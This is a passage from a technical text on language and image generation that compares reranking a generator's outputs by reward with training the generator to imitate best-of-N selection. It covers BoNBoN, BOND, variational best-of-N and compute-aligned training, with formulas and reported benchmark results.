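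On the same images, reranking scored 5.5 points below training when people judged, 10.8 points below with the detector-based judge, and 0.5 points above with the vision-language judge. An evaluation with only one of these judges could therefore have supported either method, depending on the judge.

### Reranking a generator that has already been trained

A trained generator's outputs still vary in quality, so reranking them can help. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective raises their mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves their spread unchanged. Reranking by the same reward would then add as much to the score as it did before training.

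Reranking adds less if training has already reproduced the best-of-N distribution. Taking the best of 16 outputs from a generator that imitates best-of-16 amounts to best-of-256 from the original generator. This second selection adds about 1.06 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for the first. It also moves further along the same overoptimisation curve. In the earlier example, where true quality peaked at about 1,400 candidates, taking the best of 16 outputs from a generator that imitates best-of-256 would amount to best-of-4,096, which is past the peak.

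Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model using the share of unit tests its programs passed as the reward. On programming problems from CodeContests, training raised the chance that a single program passed every test from 21.1% to 25.7%. When the trained model generated 128 programs per problem, the chance that at least one passed was 51.6%, so choosing by the same tests still doubled its success rate. But the original model reached 54.1% with 128 programs, so reranking that many worked slightly better without the training.

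Longer training can change this. On a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the best of 128 programs passed an average of 59.8% of tests with the original model, 58.6% after one pass through the training data, and 60.9% after four passes. On CodeContests, the average was 71.0% with the original model and lower after both one and four passes.

Reranking is less likely to repeat the errors of training if it uses a different reward. Bhatnagar's trained generator improved from 68.0% to 77.8% when a vision-language model that was not used in training chose among 16 images. Wang and colleagues used the same reward for training and reranking in their translation experiment.

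Zhang and colleagues restored some of the variety that training removes by combining the original and trained models. The original model wrote the answer, except that the system used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, about 4% of the time. Pass@1 was 19.0%, close to the trained model's 19.8%, and pass@256 was 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Such candidates could suit a reranker well, but both models have to run at every step.

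### Fine-tuning on the selected outputs

Developers can also train the generator to imitate reranking, which is called distillation. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Generate $N$ outputs for each training prompt.
2. Keep the one with the highest reward or weighted sum.
3. Fine-tune the generator to make these winners more probable.

If $p_N$ is the best-of-N distribution and $\pi$ the generator in training, the loss is

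$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_N}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

With unlimited data, the loss is minimized exactly at $p_N$. In practice, Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvements from training on the winners of lists of eight, and Amini and colleagues also got poor results. The loss uses only the winning output from each list and ignores the information about the reward in the other outputs.

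*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even a generator fine-tuned to imitate best-of-N perfectly is only as good as best-of-N from the original generator. Improving further takes another round of reranking and fine-tuning, using new lists from the fine-tuned generator.

### Matching the best-of-N distribution

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, learns from the best and the worst output on each list. Since $p_N(y)$ is approximately $N F(y)^{N-1} p(y)$, the ratio between their probabilities should change by a known amount:

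$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_N(y_{\text{best}})}{p_N(y_{\text{worst}})} - \log\frac{p(y_{\text{best}})}{p(y_{\text{worst}})}\right] = (N-1)\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

For $N = 8$ this is 18.15. Writing $\Delta_\pi$ for the same difference with $\pi$ in place of $p_N$, the loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta_\pi - 18.15)^2\right]$$

With the second term alone, training can lower the probability of both outputs, as long as the worst one's falls further, and the lost probability tends to go to very long answers. The first term prevents this by keeping the winners probable. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, BoNBoN achieved win rates of around 85%, measured by the reward that chose the training data, compared with 88.9% in theory for actual best-of-8. Answers stayed much closer to their original length than with other methods at similar win rates.

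Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, minimise a weighted average of the KL divergence in both directions, called the Jeffreys divergence:

$$(1-\beta)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_N \,\|\, \pi) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_N)$$

The first part is equivalent to fine-tuning on winners and encourages the generator to cover everything that best-of-N might return. The second part penalises outputs that best-of-N would rarely return, and can make the generator too narrow if used alone. Training on news summaries with the two parts weighted equally reduced both divergences.

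A large $N$ would need long lists during training, so their practical version repeatedly imitates best-of-2. Doing this perfectly $M$ times would give best-of-$2^M$, or best-of-1,024 after ten rounds. Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample one output from the current generator and two from an anchor, whose parameters are a moving average of the generator's own.
2. Make the better of the two anchor outputs more probable.
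3. Give the current output a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor outputs and 0 otherwise, and apply a reinforcement learning update with a penalty for moving away from the anchor.
4. Move the anchor slightly toward the current generator.

An output of median quality scores below both anchor outputs a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log\tfrac{1}{2}$, the logarithm of its percentile. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method gained more reward at a given KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning did with any of the four penalty strengths tested. Google used it for the Gemma 1.1 models.

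Variational best-of-N, from Amini and colleagues, minimises only $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_N)$. Apart from a correction for repeated outputs, this means using PPO to maximise

$$(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log F(y)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

They estimate the percentile $F(y)$ in advance from up to a few hundred samples per prompt. Raising $N$ then requires no extra samples, because $N$ is only a parameter in the objective.

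They tested it by training a small model to write positive film reviews. Among the trained models, their method produced half of the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence. DPO, which learns directly from comparisons, produced 42%, and PPO and BoNBoN produced 4% each. On summaries, their method beat ordinary PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly matched it at high ones. Best-of-N itself outperformed every trained model on both tasks.

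BoNBoN did much worse here than in its developers' own experiments. The tasks and settings differed, and developers usually know best how to tune their own method, so the published results don't give a reliable ranking of the three methods.

### Training a generator to be reranked

Distillation trains a generator to return a single sample. If the system will keep reranking, developers can instead train the generator so that the best of its $N$ samples scores highly. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) shows that this multiplies the training signal from each output $y$ by $N F(y)^{N-1}$, where $F(y)$ is the fraction of outputs whose reward is no higher than that of $y$. For $N = 16$, the multiplier is 13.8 at the 99th percentile and 0.0005 at the median, so the generator learns almost entirely from its best attempts and may become worse on average.

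Bagirov and colleagues trained their coding model in this way. The best of 128 programs passed 71.8% of tests on CodeContests and 61.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 71.0% and 59.8% for the original model. Single programs also improved. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of updates per batch reached 70.1% and 60.8%, so the special objective contributed 1.7 and 0.8 points.

### What training gives up

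Training builds the reward and its weights into the generator's parameters. When preferences change, reranking needs only a new reward model, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out, while a trained generator needs retraining. Users of a trained generator can't adjust the balance between accuracy and fluency unless the developer has trained a generator for each setting or used a method designed for adjustable weights. Without reranking, the system also lacks candidate scores, which it could use to decide when to generate more candidates for a difficult input or reject the whole list.

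A poor choice of weights is therefore harder to correct after training than when reranking. In the earlier example of two conflicting rewards, selecting with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 lowered the second reward. A reranker could switch to equal weights, which raise both rewards, on the next request. A generator distilled from the old choices would continue to lower the second reward. Reranking its outputs with new weights could fix this, but would again require generating a list for every request.

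Developers can keep some of this freedom by storing the original generator, the candidate lists and each reward's separate scores. They can then use new weights to select winners from the same lists and retrain the original generator with BoNBoN or simple fine-tuning, without generating or scoring more candidates. Reinforcement learning and BOND need fresh outputs throughout training, so changing the weights with these methods requires another full run.
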